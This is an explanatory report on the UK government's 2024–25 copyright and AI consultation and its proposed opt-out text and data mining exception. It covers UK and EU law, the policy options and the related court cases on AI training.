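# The UK's 2024–25 consultation on copyright and AI and its proposed opt-out exception for text and data mining

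## What did UK law say about training AI on copyright works when the consultation opened?

In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI, covering the use of books, journalism, music, pictures and other protected works to train AI models. Ministers favoured a new copyright exception, a rule that lets people use a work without its owner's permission. It would have let developers copy works for text and data mining unless the owner had opted out, and required them to disclose what they used. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns, and the government counted AI training as a form of it. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 3% of respondents supported the proposal. In the same report, ministers said it was no longer their preferred way forward.

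The law they had wanted to change sits mostly in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, or CDPA.

### What copyright protects

Copyright arises automatically in original writing (including computer code), music, drama and art, and in sound recordings, films and broadcasts. The right holder is whoever owns or controls the copyright, often a publisher or record label rather than the person who made the work. A pop song can have several right holders, because the composer, the lyricist, the producer of the recording and the performers may each have separate rights in it.

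Only right holders may copy a work, distribute copies, perform it in public or put it online, or allow others to do so. Anyone else who copies all or a substantial part of a work without permission, usually given as a licence, infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The existing exceptions cover quotation, news reporting, teaching and libraries, among other things.

Copyright protects expression, such as a writer's choice of words or the particular lines of a drawing. Anyone may use the facts, ideas and methods in a work. In an example given by the UK Government, a rival journalist may report the same facts as a news article but may not take its wording. Much of the argument about AI concerns this distinction. Developers say they want the facts and patterns in a work, which nobody owns, but software must first take in the protected text to extract them, and in practice that means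 making a copy.

UK law also defines copying broadly. Under section 17 of the CDPA, it includes storing a work electronically in any medium and making copies that are "transient or are incidental to some other use of the work". In one ruling, a judge concluded from this that copyright restricts even loading a work into a computer's working memory.

### Where training makes copies

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that developers train on billions of items of text or images and can then adapt to many tasks. The government's 2026 report and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) both trace what happens to that material. It is copied at nearly every step, though the law is more settled for some steps than for others.

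A third party often collects the training material, rather than the AI company itself. Common Crawl copies web pages on a huge scale and hosts the copies. The LAION datasets contain descriptions of images but link to the images rather than storing them. The Pile combined many online datasets, including Books3, a collection of pirated books that has since been taken down. Anyone who assembles such a collection in the UK will probably make copies within section 17, and so infringe unless an exception applies. Links are harder to judge, because infringement depends on whether the link brings the work to a new public that could not otherwise have reached it.

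The AI company then downloads the dataset. A download is a copy, and section 17 applies to every kind of work and every kind of storage, so a company that downloads the dataset in the UK needs a licence or an exception.

Engineers then pre-process the data by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful or low-quality items and breaking text into small units, which they represent as numbers. They may also compress images into a mathematical summary of shapes and textures. The UK Government uses a cartoon mouse to explain when such a summary is still a copy. Ears, whiskers and a tail are generic, but the way an artist shapes and combines them is creative expression. If the compressed file keeps those expressive elements, it remains a copy, however small it is. Officials say it is a matter of debate whether the compressed representations developers use in practice keep them.

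During training, a model makes repeated predictions. A language model predicts the next word in a sentence, and an image model predicts the visual noise that developers have added to a picture. After each prediction, the training software corrects the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each work changes the weights only slightly, and the finished model does not store works in the way a database does. Google, in its response to the consultation, described what the model retains as "learned relationships". But models sometimes memorise content, especially when it appears repeatedly in the training data. A Munich court has since held, in a case that the music rights body GEMA brought against OpenAI, that song lyrics in a model's output were evidence that the model had memorised them.

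A developer needed a licence or an exception for each copy it made when downloading and processing works for training. Those copies are made before the trained model exists, so the much-debated question of whether the model "contains" the works matters less to the legality of training than it might seem.

Copying can also continue after a model is finished. Many UK start-ups take a model that a larger firm built abroad and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents while answering. Both can involve new copies, which UK start-ups often make in the UK.

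### The two exceptions that developers cite

Some developers have argued that UK law already excused their copying. They point to two exceptions.

Section 28A of the CDPA allows temporary copies that are transient or incidental and are an integral and essential part of a technological process. The copy's sole purpose must be to enable either a transmission across a network by an intermediary or a lawful use of the work, and it must have no independent economic significance. The section does not cover computer programs or databases, so developers cannot rely on it when they copy code to train a model.

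The government added this section in 2003 to implement an EU directive, whose drafters had web browsing and caching in mind. Lord Sumption explained the section's limits in *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case about customers who viewed news-monitoring reports online. He relied partly on an earlier European case with facts close to data mining. Infopaq, a Danish monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles, converted the scans to searchable text, extracted each keyword with the five words on either side, and printed the extract. The European court held that the three digital copies might qualify for the exception, provided that the system deleted them automatically once they were no longer technically necessary. The printout could not qualify, because it lasted until a person chose to destroy it.

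On that reasoning, a developer might have an argument if its software reads a page and automatically wipes it, but seems to have very little if it keeps a corpus on its servers, cleans it and reuses it for the next model. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University of London, told the Lords committee that large-scale generative training does not meet the conditions, a reading that fits the case law. She added that the government would not have considered a new exception if an existing one already covered such training. That point is weaker, since governments sometimes legislate to settle a doubt.

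Section 29A is the only UK exception written expressly for data mining. Ministers inserted it through the Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations (2014). A person may copy a work for computational analysis if they have lawful access to it, for example through an open web page or a paid subscription. The analysis must be solely for non-commercial research, and the copy must carry an acknowledgement of the source unless that is impossible. A publisher cannot remove this right by contract.

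But a researcher who passes the copies to anyone else, or uses them for another purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for its researchers, says the exception excludes any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose. So a university team can mine a set of journal articles and publish its findings, but it cannot pass its copies of the articles to a company that wants to build a product.

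Google and Microsoft told the Lords committee that this line between commercial and non-commercial research no longer suits how people develop AI, because universities and companies work together and often mean to commercialise the result. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, wanted section 29A to cover all research and development before a product reaches the market. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, objected that developers would then train their models for free just when publishers have the most bargaining power. It called the obstacle to sharing datasets a "feature, not a bug". None of them disputed that section 29A currently excludes companies training commercial models.

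### The place of copying

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where a copy is made governs that copy. If a developer copies a British novelist's book onto its servers in the United States, the novelist has to rely on American law.

Large AI firms told the UK Government that they train their foundation models outside the UK, mostly in the United States. There they rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The EU, Japan and Singapore have wider exceptions for data mining than the UK does.

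UK law was therefore strict about copying in the UK but had little effect on most of the training that British creators were complaining about. Even in Getty Images v Stability AI, a High Court case pending when the consultation opened, Getty later dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that any had happened in the UK. The strict rule mainly burdened developers who could not easily train models elsewhere. Smaller British developers have less money for legal advice and foreign operations, and a firm that fine-tunes a model on specialist data may have no practical way to do so abroad.

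### Unclear law, or clear law that nobody enforced?

Ministers justified the consultation largely by claiming that the law was uncertain. In the foreword to the UK Government's consultation document, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that the application of copyright to AI training "is disputed" and that the uncertainty was holding back investment. Meta and Microsoft also both complained to the Lords committee of "legal uncertainty".

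Yet a few pages after the foreword, the same document states plainly that copying works to train AI models requires a licence unless an exception applies. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said much the same in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament dated 3 March, a week after the consultation closed. The government seems to have had no doubt about the general rule, at least.

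Witnesses from the creative industries unanimously told the Lords committee that the law was clear and that training on their works required consent, but they lacked a way to enforce it. The Independent Society of Musicians said the problem was "the lack of effective enforcement in the AI context". Developers disclosed little about their training data, so a photographer or songwriter often could not find out whether a company had used their work, let alone where it had made the copies.

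Technology companies mostly responded by arguing about what training is. The CCIA's *AI and Copyright* (2025), a briefing by a trade association for technology firms, compares data mining to reading or listening to music as a step towards cultural literacy. The comparison is relevant because people don't need a licence to learn from a book. Matthew Sinclair, also of the CCIA, told peers that any one work contributes "in effect, zero" to a large training set, and Meta described training as extracting grammatical patterns and other non-expressive data.

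The comparison between AI training and human reading has some basis in law. Lord Sumption began his 2013 judgment by observing that merely reading or viewing a work does not infringe copyright, even if the copy is pirated. But the case reached the Supreme Court because a computer makes copies when a person reads a web page, and the readers needed section 28A to excuse those copies. If a browser's cache requires an exception, it is hard to see why a stored collection of millions of books would not. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, told the Lords committee that the analogy with human learning has "intuitive appeal" but rejected it as a legal argument because building a dataset almost always involves copying. The US Copyright Office has also found the analogy faulty, reasoning that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas AI training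 starts from perfect digital copies.

No UK court had decided whether unlicensed training infringes copyright or whether section 28A permits it. It was also unclear whether a compressed image or a set of model weights counts as a copy. Ministers were probably right that litigation would take years to settle these questions. But the questions were narrower than the foreword suggested, and they gave a commercial developer little reason to think it could download a library of copyright books in London without a licence.

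The UK Government wrote in the consultation document that leading developers train in jurisdictions with "clearer or more permissive rules". American law is not obviously clearer. By March 2026, more than 70 copyright cases over AI had reportedly begun in US courts, most of them involving fair use. If developers still preferred to train there, permissiveness seems a better explanation than clarity, if copyright explains the choice at all. Right holders suspected this too, and took talk of "clarifying" the law as a polite way of proposing to weaken it.

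### The earlier attempt, 2021 to 2024

They had reason for suspicion, because a previous government had tried to do just that.

On 29 October 2021 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency responsible for copyright, opened a consultation on AI and intellectual property. It ran until 7 January 2022, according to The IPKat's *UK Government will introduce a new text and data mining copyright exception* (2022), and covered data mining, works without a human author, and patents for AI-devised inventions. The IPO's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* reports 88 written submissions.

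On 28 June 2022, the government announced that it would introduce a copyright exception for data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, with no way for right holders to opt out. In a press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, it presented this as a use of the UK's freedom to write its own copyright law after Brexit. Right holders would still be able to control and charge for access to their works, but they could not charge extra for mining, so they would have nothing to charge for when a work was on an open web page that was free to access.

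Only 13 of the 88 responses had favoured a broad exception for any purpose, according to a policy brief by Bosher (2023), and those came largely from researchers, libraries and archives such as the British Library. The music industry strongly opposed the exception. The head of its trade body, UK Music, predicted in *Cross party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* that it would enable "music laundering".

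On 17 January 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the IPO to pause the changes immediately, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. In a passage quoted in *AI and the creative industries*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, peers called the proposals "misguided" and thought the IPO had taken too little account of the harm to the creative industries.

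Two weeks later, George Freeman, the science minister responsible for both AI and intellectual property, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property rights for creative workers* dates the debate to 1 February 2023. When pressed on whether this was official policy, Freeman conceded that other ministers had not yet formally approved it. He also said that the plan had come out after he left the government, in a period of turmoil. He seems to have misremembered, because the June 2022 press release quotes him, as science minister, praising the new rules as a catalyst for innovators.

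Freeman thought the problem remained. Life scientists and social scientists had told the IPO that they struggled to find anyone who could give permission for material on the internet. He wanted a compromise in which creators who objected could "just opt out" and others could license their work on fair terms. He also complained of a lack of data on which to base policy.

The government next sought a voluntary code of practice. In *Copyright* (Freeman, 2023), a written answer dated 2 May, the minister confirmed that the government had dropped the broad exception and promised that AI developers and right holders would help to draw up the code by the summer. No code appeared that summer, and in January 2024 the government was still promising to report on the work early that year, according to *UK code of practice on copyright and AI* (Copyright Agency, 2024), a notice from an Australian licensing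 body. In February 2024 ministers acknowledged that the two sides could not agree on an effective voluntary code.

That left the law as it had been since 2014. After Labour won the general election in July 2024, its government launched a new consultation with four options, of which it preferred an exception that right holders could opt out of. The IPO published the consultation jointly with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. It ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025.

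## What four options did the government offer, and why did it favour an opt-out?

The four options ranged from leaving the law alone to letting developers copy almost anything without permission. The UK Government said in the consultation document that it would judge them against three objectives: control, access and transparency.

Control meant that right holders should be able to license their work, seek payment for it and decide whether developers use it. Access meant that developers should be able to use large volumes of online content "easily, lawfully and without infringing copyright". Transparency meant clearer rules, and more openness about the works used to train a model and the material it generates.

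The Intellectual Property Office's *Summary assessment of options*, an annex to the consultation, listed signs of success. If right holders gained control, licensing deals should grow in number and value. If developers gained access, even small British firms should get enough material at a reasonable cost, and companies should train models in the UK instead of abroad. With more transparency, creators and small firms should understand the rules, and right holders should be more confident that they would know whether someone had used their work.

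The government's objectives largely determined its choice. Ministers wanted developers to be able to copy works on a large scale and owners to have control over that copying. Developers cannot easily copy at that scale if they must ask every owner first, but owners have no control if developers need not ask anyone, so only a compromise could meet both aims. An opt-out meets them only if the right to refuse counts as control, which a songwriter who thinks control means being asked first would dispute.

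### No change, compulsory licences or a broad exception

Option 0 was to do nothing, which would have left section 29A limited to non-commercial research.

Ministers said that if the law stayed the same, right holders would still struggle to enforce their rights and developers, especially small ones, would still face legal risks. They also did not want to wait for court rulings. Chris Bryant, the minister for the creative industries, presented the consultation to the Commons on 18 December 2024 and said that courts in different countries might disagree and that individual cases might not settle the law for everyone. The IPO made the better argument that a ruling was unlikely to bring transparency, because existing law contained no specific disclosure duties for a court to clarify.

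Option 1 would have required developers to obtain an express licence before training on any copyright work. It would also have applied to models trained abroad, so a company offering its service in the UK could not have avoided the rule by training in the United States. That would have closed the gap that made UK law ineffective against the largest developers. The government accepted that this option offered creators "a clear route to remuneration". The IPO thought it would help small right holders in particular, and that ministers could add disclosure duties and make enforcement easier.

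The government objected that requiring licences in all cases would drive AI developers away. Developers would need permission from a great many copyright owners, some of whom would never reply, and could instead go to the EU or the United States, where the rules are looser. The government predicted less investment and doubted that AI firms would buy more licences.

The government also warned that foreign models might be hard to keep out of the UK market, and that some of the best might not be available there. These warnings are in tension, since a company has little reason to withdraw a product over a rule that nobody can enforce. Both could come true if only cautious companies left. Some companies might instead have paid for licences to keep their British customers. The government did not estimate how many would pay and how many would leave, though the case against option 1 largely depends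 on those numbers.

Option 2 was a broad exception that would have let anyone mine copyright works for any purpose, with few or no restrictions. It resembled the plan that the previous government announced in 2022 and dropped in 2023. The consultation document gives Singapore as an example of a country with such an exception, and the United States as one where fair use may have a similar effect.

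Developers would have gained most from option 2, but right holders could not have refused mining or charged for it. Ministers thought this option "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors". A fair use rule might still have required a licence for some uses, but people would have had to go to court to find out which. The IPO noted that this favours firms that can afford lawyers.

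The government also doubted that a very broad exception would comply with the UK's treaty obligations. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *How can AI and copyright co-exist?*, took this as a reference to the three-step test in two intellectual property treaties, the Berne Convention and the TRIPS Agreement. The test allows exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the right holder's legitimate interests.

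### The argument for an opt-out

Option 3 was an exception for data mining that would not apply where right holders had reserved their rights, combined with disclosure duties for developers. The government called it "the primary object of this consultation" and took the outline from a similar exception in EU law. Its argument had six main premises, and most of them were predictions:

- **The current law fails both sides.** This is a claim about the present, and complaints from both sides supported it.
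- **Neither the courts nor a voluntary agreement will fix the problem soon.** This is a prediction, but a fairly safe one, because talks on a voluntary code had already failed.
- **Developers will train more models in the UK if they can copy works whose owners have not objected.** This is a prediction about what companies will do.
- **Right holders will have simple tools for opting out.** This is also a prediction. The government itself wrote that the existing tools had "significant technical limitations".
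- **Developers will respect opt-outs, and disclosure will expose those that do not.** This is a prediction about rules that nobody had yet designed.
- **Developers will pay for works that owners withhold.** This is a prediction too, and the government admitted that it was unclear how far the EU's exception had led to more licensing.

Creators already had a legal right to refuse the use of their work. Option 3 offered them a better chance of enforcing that right, but they would lose it for any work they did not opt out.

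Bryant's best argument for accepting this bargain was that the right was worth little if companies could copy the same works abroad. He feared that within two or three years AI companies abroad would have scraped all UK content, and he wanted to "bring all that home" so that developers would work under UK law and pay for licences. But that depended on training moving to the UK. Under UK law, an opt-out would have had no more force over training in the United States than copyright already did.

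Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, asked the government for examples of opt-outs that had protected creators. Bryant, the minister replying, said there were none, and that this was why the system needed to change.

The government's account of the current law soon changed. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, telling MPs on 22 May 2025 that existing copyright law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose". Five months earlier, he had presented to Parliament a consultation document that cited "legal uncertainty" in its foreword as holding back investment. The new position is easier to defend, since the copying that creators complained about had happened under the existing law. But it is a weaker argument for an exception, because a government that thinks the law is clear but ineffective could just as well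 choose option 1 and enforce it.

### The conditions

The government called disclosure rules and easy ways to opt out fundamental, and wrote that it "would not introduce an exception without them". Bryant told MPs that the parts of the package were "contingent upon each other". Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, asked him whether the exception would fail if the technology failed, and he agreed that there could be no commercial exception without a proper system for reserving rights.

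Lord Vallance, a technology minister, gave the House of Lords a similar undertaking on 30 January 2025, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Creative Industries* (2025). He said opt-outs would have to be simple, effective and accessible for right holders of all sizes. He conceded that the available tools were "not good enough yet" but thought they were "coming along very fast".

These promises ruled out passing the exception before the tools were ready, but they left ministers to decide when the tools were good enough. Vallance's condition was that the government should be "confident", and neither he nor the consultation document set a measurable standard, such as how many photographers had to be able to use a tool. The IPO's signs of success could not serve as that standard, because most of them would appear only after the law had changed.

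Because the measures were tied together, right holders also could not count on getting the part they wanted without the rest. John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, asked Bryant to promise a transparency law whatever the outcome of the consultation. Bryant replied that the government had presented a package because it wanted a "win-win". If ministers had kept to the full package, a failure to build good opt-out tools would also have left creators without a transparency law.

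### What the summary assessment added

Responding to a complaint that ministers had not assessed the effect on creators, Vallance told peers that the IPO's annex ran to 22 pages and had a green rating from the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that scrutinises such assessments. He also acknowledged that the annex contained no detailed data on economic impact.

The Intellectual Property Office rated option 3's overall effect as positive but could not put a monetary value on it, partly because respondents to the 2021 consultation had supplied almost no figures. Officials expected much of the benefit to come from legal certainty. But they also expected certainty to increase "regardless of the detail of our approach", and they thought option 1 would reduce uncertainty too. Certainty is therefore a good reason to change the law, but it gives little reason to choose option 3 over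 option 1.

The IPO prepared a full scorecard only for option 3, so its claim that this option would bring "the highest overall benefits to business" is based on a few paragraphs of reasoning about the other options rather than a side-by-side estimate.

The scorecard's details are less encouraging for creators than its overall rating. Officials classed most of the possible costs to right holders as direct, meaning immediate or unavoidable. These included learning the new rules, setting up opt-outs and perhaps losing revenue. They classed all the benefits to right holders, including new licence fees, as indirect, and did the same for the benefits to developers.

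The UK's creative industries include about 265,000 businesses, and 93% of creative firms have fewer than ten employees. The IPO thought total set-up costs could be "in the order of millions of pounds", but it had no estimate of the cost per business. If every creative business opted out, a total of £10 million would be less than £40 each. That figure is plausible if opting out takes about an hour, but not if a photographer has to register thousands of pictures in several systems.

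The IPO expected more licensing deals but was uncertain whether right holders' licensing revenue would rise or fall. If all the mainstream news publishers opted out, a company whose chatbot answers factual questions would have more reason to pay them. But a developer that wanted pictures of cats and dogs could probably find millions whose owners had not opted out and use them for free, so a photographer who had opted out would struggle to sell a licence for similar pictures.

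The right to opt out would have been worth most to people whose work is hard to replace. The IPO expected larger businesses to gain more from licensing, while some smaller ones might gain only from free access to other people's content. It nevertheless rated the distributional effects as neutral, because it expected the opt-out to protect small right holders. It also listed the assumptions that licensing revenue would not fall and that opting out would not be too burdensome, both of which many creators doubted.

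The IPO also said that some of the initial gain would leave the UK economy if the developers that benefited were foreign-owned. Ministers rarely mentioned this in their speeches.

### Had ministers already decided?

Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, told Bryant in the December debate that the government had "already picked one side" and complained that it had launched a ten-week consultation just before Christmas. Bryant denied taking sides and refused to extend the deadline, saying he wanted to "crack on". Vallance later assured peers that "this is a genuine consultation".

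A consultation can be genuine even when the government states a preference, because people then know what it is likely to do and can criticise the details instead of guessing. The government also described three alternatives, asked respondents which option they preferred and why, and said that ministers had "not settled on the precise nature" of any intervention.

Other passages support Spencer. The Intellectual Property Office (IPO) wrote that the government had "rejected" option 0 but would still seek views on it. The consultation document also says that ministers would use the responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach", which suggests that they had already chosen the approach. In its online survey, *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the IPO asked whether option 3 was most likely to meet the objectives before asking which option respondents preferred.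 The next nine questions in the consultation document all concerned the proposed exception and how right holders would opt out of it.

On 13 January 2025, with six weeks left for responses, the government made its position look firmer by publishing the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a set of 50 recommendations it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Recommendation 24, which Clifford set out in five sentences without figures, was to reform the UK's data mining rules so that they were "at least as competitive as the EU". The EU already had an opt-out exception for commercial mining, so options 0 and 1 could hardly have met that standard.

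In his foreword to the government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed the plan and said he was happy to "take the recommendations forward". Complete Music Update (2025), a music industry news service, reported that the plan implied ministers had "already picked one" of the consultation's options. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a campaign group for right holders, rejected Clifford's claim that UK law was uncertain in its statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and urged ministers to learn from the EU's shortcomings.

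The detailed response was more cautious than Starmer's foreword. Officials wrote "Agree" beside most recommendations, but beside recommendation 24 they wrote only that the government had launched a consultation. They seem to have taken care not to commit ministers to the reform before the consultation responses were in.

Ministers had probably decided to change the law, and roughly how, but were still unsure whether they could make the plan work. People who wanted a better opt-out could influence the details, while those who opposed any commercial exception had to change the government's mind.

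By May 2025 they had at least partly succeeded. Kyle told MPs that he regretted naming a preferred option because "it appeared to some that I had taken a side". He said he had believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together, but now accepted that it could not. He said this only after the Lords had repeatedly amended a data bill to require transparency from AI developers, so his change of mind is weak evidence of how open the government had been in December.

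## How would the opt-out exception have worked?

Option 3 would have let AI developers in the UK copy works without asking, on certain conditions. The UK Government described it in the consultation document as a package with four features:

- The exception would cover data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones.
- It would apply only to works to which the developer had lawful access.
- It would not apply if the right holder had reserved their rights in the work. The developer would then need a licence.
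- Developers would have to be more open about the sources of their training material.

The biggest change was allowing commercial use, since section 29A covers only non-commercial research. Ministers offered right holders the other three features in return. How useful those would have been depended on details the government had mostly not settled.

Suppose an illustrator draws a fox in a raincoat. She puts the picture on her own website with a notice that nobody may mine it without a licence. The notice is a machine-readable reservation, meaning that software can detect it and act on it. A gallery that sells her prints shows the picture, with her permission, on an open web page without a reservation. A pirate site has also posted it without one. Under existing law, a company that wants to train a commercial model in the UK needs a licence to copy the picture from any of these sites.

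### Lawful access

The government said lawful access would include works "made available on the internet" and works that developers could access under a contract, such as a subscription. It wanted right holders to be able to include a charge for mining in the price of access. That would suit a publisher of research journals, which already sells subscriptions. But the fox is free to view on the illustrator's site and the gallery's, so her only protection there would be the reservation.

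Respondents disagreed about what lawful access meant. The UK government noted in its 2026 report that some found the term "ambiguous", and that some researchers feared a cautious interpretation would keep them from material they needed. Many right holders thought the term was clear and wanted a narrow reading. They said it excluded pirated material, and that a company with a music streaming subscription should be able to listen to the songs but not mine them.

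The government did not specify who had to have made a work available on the internet. Read literally, its description would give a developer lawful access to anything on an open web page, including the pirate copy of the fox illustration. Ministers probably didn't intend that, because the condition would then exclude very little online. But a narrower reading is harder to apply, because a developer can avoid well-known pirate libraries but cannot easily tell whether a fan who posted the fox on a blog had the illustrator's permission.

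### Rights the exception would have left alone

The exception would have permitted only copying for data mining. It would not have let anyone communicate a work to the public, so a company that built a dataset in the UK could not have put the works it had copied online for other developers to download. It might have been able to publish links to where the works appeared online instead, as LAION does with its image datasets.

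The exception also would not have excused infringing outputs. If a user asked an image generator for a fox in a raincoat and got a recognisable copy of the illustrator's drawing, the illustrator could still have sued. She would have had no copyright claim over a different fox in a similar style, because copyright does not protect style.

The rules on secondary infringement, which cover people who import, possess or deal in infringing copies, would also have stayed the same. The 2026 report points out that these rules apply only if a copy of the work is present, and a trained model may not contain one. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court accepted that a model trained abroad could count as an "article" that someone might unlawfully import, but found that Stability's model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. An appeal was pending when the government published its report.

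The exception would have covered retrieval-augmented generation to the extent that it involved copying and analysing works. An AI search engine could therefore have copied the gallery's page to answer a question about fox illustrations, as long as nobody had reserved the rights. Its answer still could not have reproduced a substantial part of what it found.

### One picture on three websites

The government said that a developer who copied a work despite a reservation would infringe copyright. It did not decide whether a reservation on one copy should also apply to all other copies of the work. It wrote in the consultation document that this broader effect "may be desirable" and that developers would then have to make efforts to avoid "any expression of the same work". In question 6, it asked what a developer should do when it finds a reservation on one copy.

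For the fox, the two rules lead to these results:

| Where the picture is | If the reservation binds one copy | If the reservation binds the work |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrator's site, with a reservation | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Gallery's site, without a reservation | Free to copy | Licence needed, at least if reasonable efforts would have identified the picture |
| Pirate site, without a reservation | Licence probably needed, because access is not lawful | Licence needed because of the reservation, and probably because access is not lawful |

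A developer needs only one copy of a picture to train on it, so a reservation on one copy does little if another, such as the gallery's, is legally available without one. The illustrator could ask the gallery to add a reservation, but she would have to do the same with every magazine, shop and festival that had shown the fox picture with her permission. If she missed one, developers could use that copy for free.

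Right holders therefore wanted reservations to apply more widely. According to the UK government, they thought that once a right holder had opted a work out in one place, or registered it in a database, nobody should be able to mine it. The Alliance for IP, which represents right holders, said a reservation must apply "irrespective of when, where and how" someone might copy the work.

Developers preferred opt-out signals attached to a particular online location, where web crawlers (programs that visit web pages and copy their content) can read them. Google said right holders should have "choice and control" and pointed to robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages of a website crawlers may visit. A crawler could follow such a file without identifying the works on the site or their creators.

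Developers have a practical reason for their preference. If the illustrator's site blocks crawlers, a developer that respects the block never downloads the fox from her site, so it has nothing to compare with the gallery's copy and cannot tell that the picture is reserved. A reservation that applies to every copy of a work therefore needs something like a searchable register of reserved works. Developers would have to be able to find the fox in that register even if somebody had cropped their copy or changed its colours.

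The government's talk of "efforts" also raises the question of what happens when they fail. A company that copies a work without permission normally infringes copyright even if it made an honest mistake. If a developer searched the register, failed to match the cropped fox picture and used the gallery's copy, the government could have treated it as an infringer or excused it for trying. Excusing the developer would leave the illustrator with much less protection, but developers might find the exception too risky to rely on if honest mistakes counted as infringement.

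### The European model and its courts

The government based option 3 on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 requires member states to let people copy lawfully accessible works for that purpose unless the right holder has expressly reserved their rights by appropriate means, which have to be machine-readable for online content. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research.

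Ministers promised more certainty than EU law offered about which reservations of rights were valid. European judges had been struggling with that question, most prominently in a German case about a photograph.

The photographer Robert Kneschke had a picture on the website of a stock photo agency that prohibited automated downloading and scraping. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, downloaded the picture while building a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Kneschke asked the Regional Court of Hamburg to stop LAION from using his photograph for AI training.

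The court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on the exception for scientific research, so it did not have to decide how the general exception in Article 4 applied, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* explains. Although the judges did comment on Article 4, the judgment was therefore less useful to commercial developers than the headlines suggested.

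*Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that Kneschke lost his appeal on 10 December 2025. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg went further than the lower court, finding that both the research exception and the general one covered LAION, and that the opt-out was not machine-readable, according to the law firm Freshfields. The general exception also covered preparatory work, such as downloading an image and checking whether it matched its description. The UK government relied on the Hamburg rulings when it predicted that option 3 would make it somewhat easier to assemble datasets in the UK.

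ECIJA's *Germany*, another law firm's note, says the appeal judges found that a plain-text clause was not enough when LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021, and that they required evidence that a system could have identified and processed the reservation automatically at the time. heise online's *AI Training* adds that right holders must make reservations machine-readable and users must prove that they comply with them. Right holders cannot opt out of the research exception. Hogan Lovells lists a further appeal as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

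Courts elsewhere have interpreted Article 4 differently. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that it prescribes no single technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted that a ban on scraping or data mining in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough to reserve rights. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares the two rulings with the Hamburg one and notes that neither concerned AI training.

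So if the illustrator had written under her fox that AI companies must not train on it, the legal effect might have depended on the country and the year. Language models now read ordinary sentences well, so a notice that crawlers could not process in 2021 may be machine-readable today. A test based on the state of technology lets the law adapt, but neither she nor a developer can be sure of the answer until a court has heard evidence. The UK's plan to recognise reservations in an "accepted format" would have avoided much of this uncertainty, provided there was agreement on the formats.

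In a case over song lyrics, a Munich court distinguished between creating a dataset, training a model and using the model later, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. It found infringement in lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised. A developer may therefore be covered by an exception for the copies it makes while analysing works but still be liable for a copy that remains in its model. Option 3 would probably have left UK developers with the same risk, because it covered only copying for data mining.

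### The EU's highest court

The EU Court of Justice had not ruled on AI training by early December 2026. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, came from a court in Budapest. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complained that Google had used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the company sued under the EU's special right for press publishers and did not claim copyright in the articles.

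On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026), one of the court's advocates general, advised the judges in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* not to answer the questions about training because they were hypothetical. Nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

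Szpunar answered the questions anyway, for completeness. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, summarises his view that Article 4 generally permits training a large language model on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as suitable and thought that even a clause in a website's terms of use might count, if current crawlers could reliably understand it.

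On that reading, a developer in the EU could not copy the fox illustration from the pirate site, whether or not the illustrator had reserved their rights. Because of the word "obviously", it is less clear whether the developer could copy it from the fan's blog.

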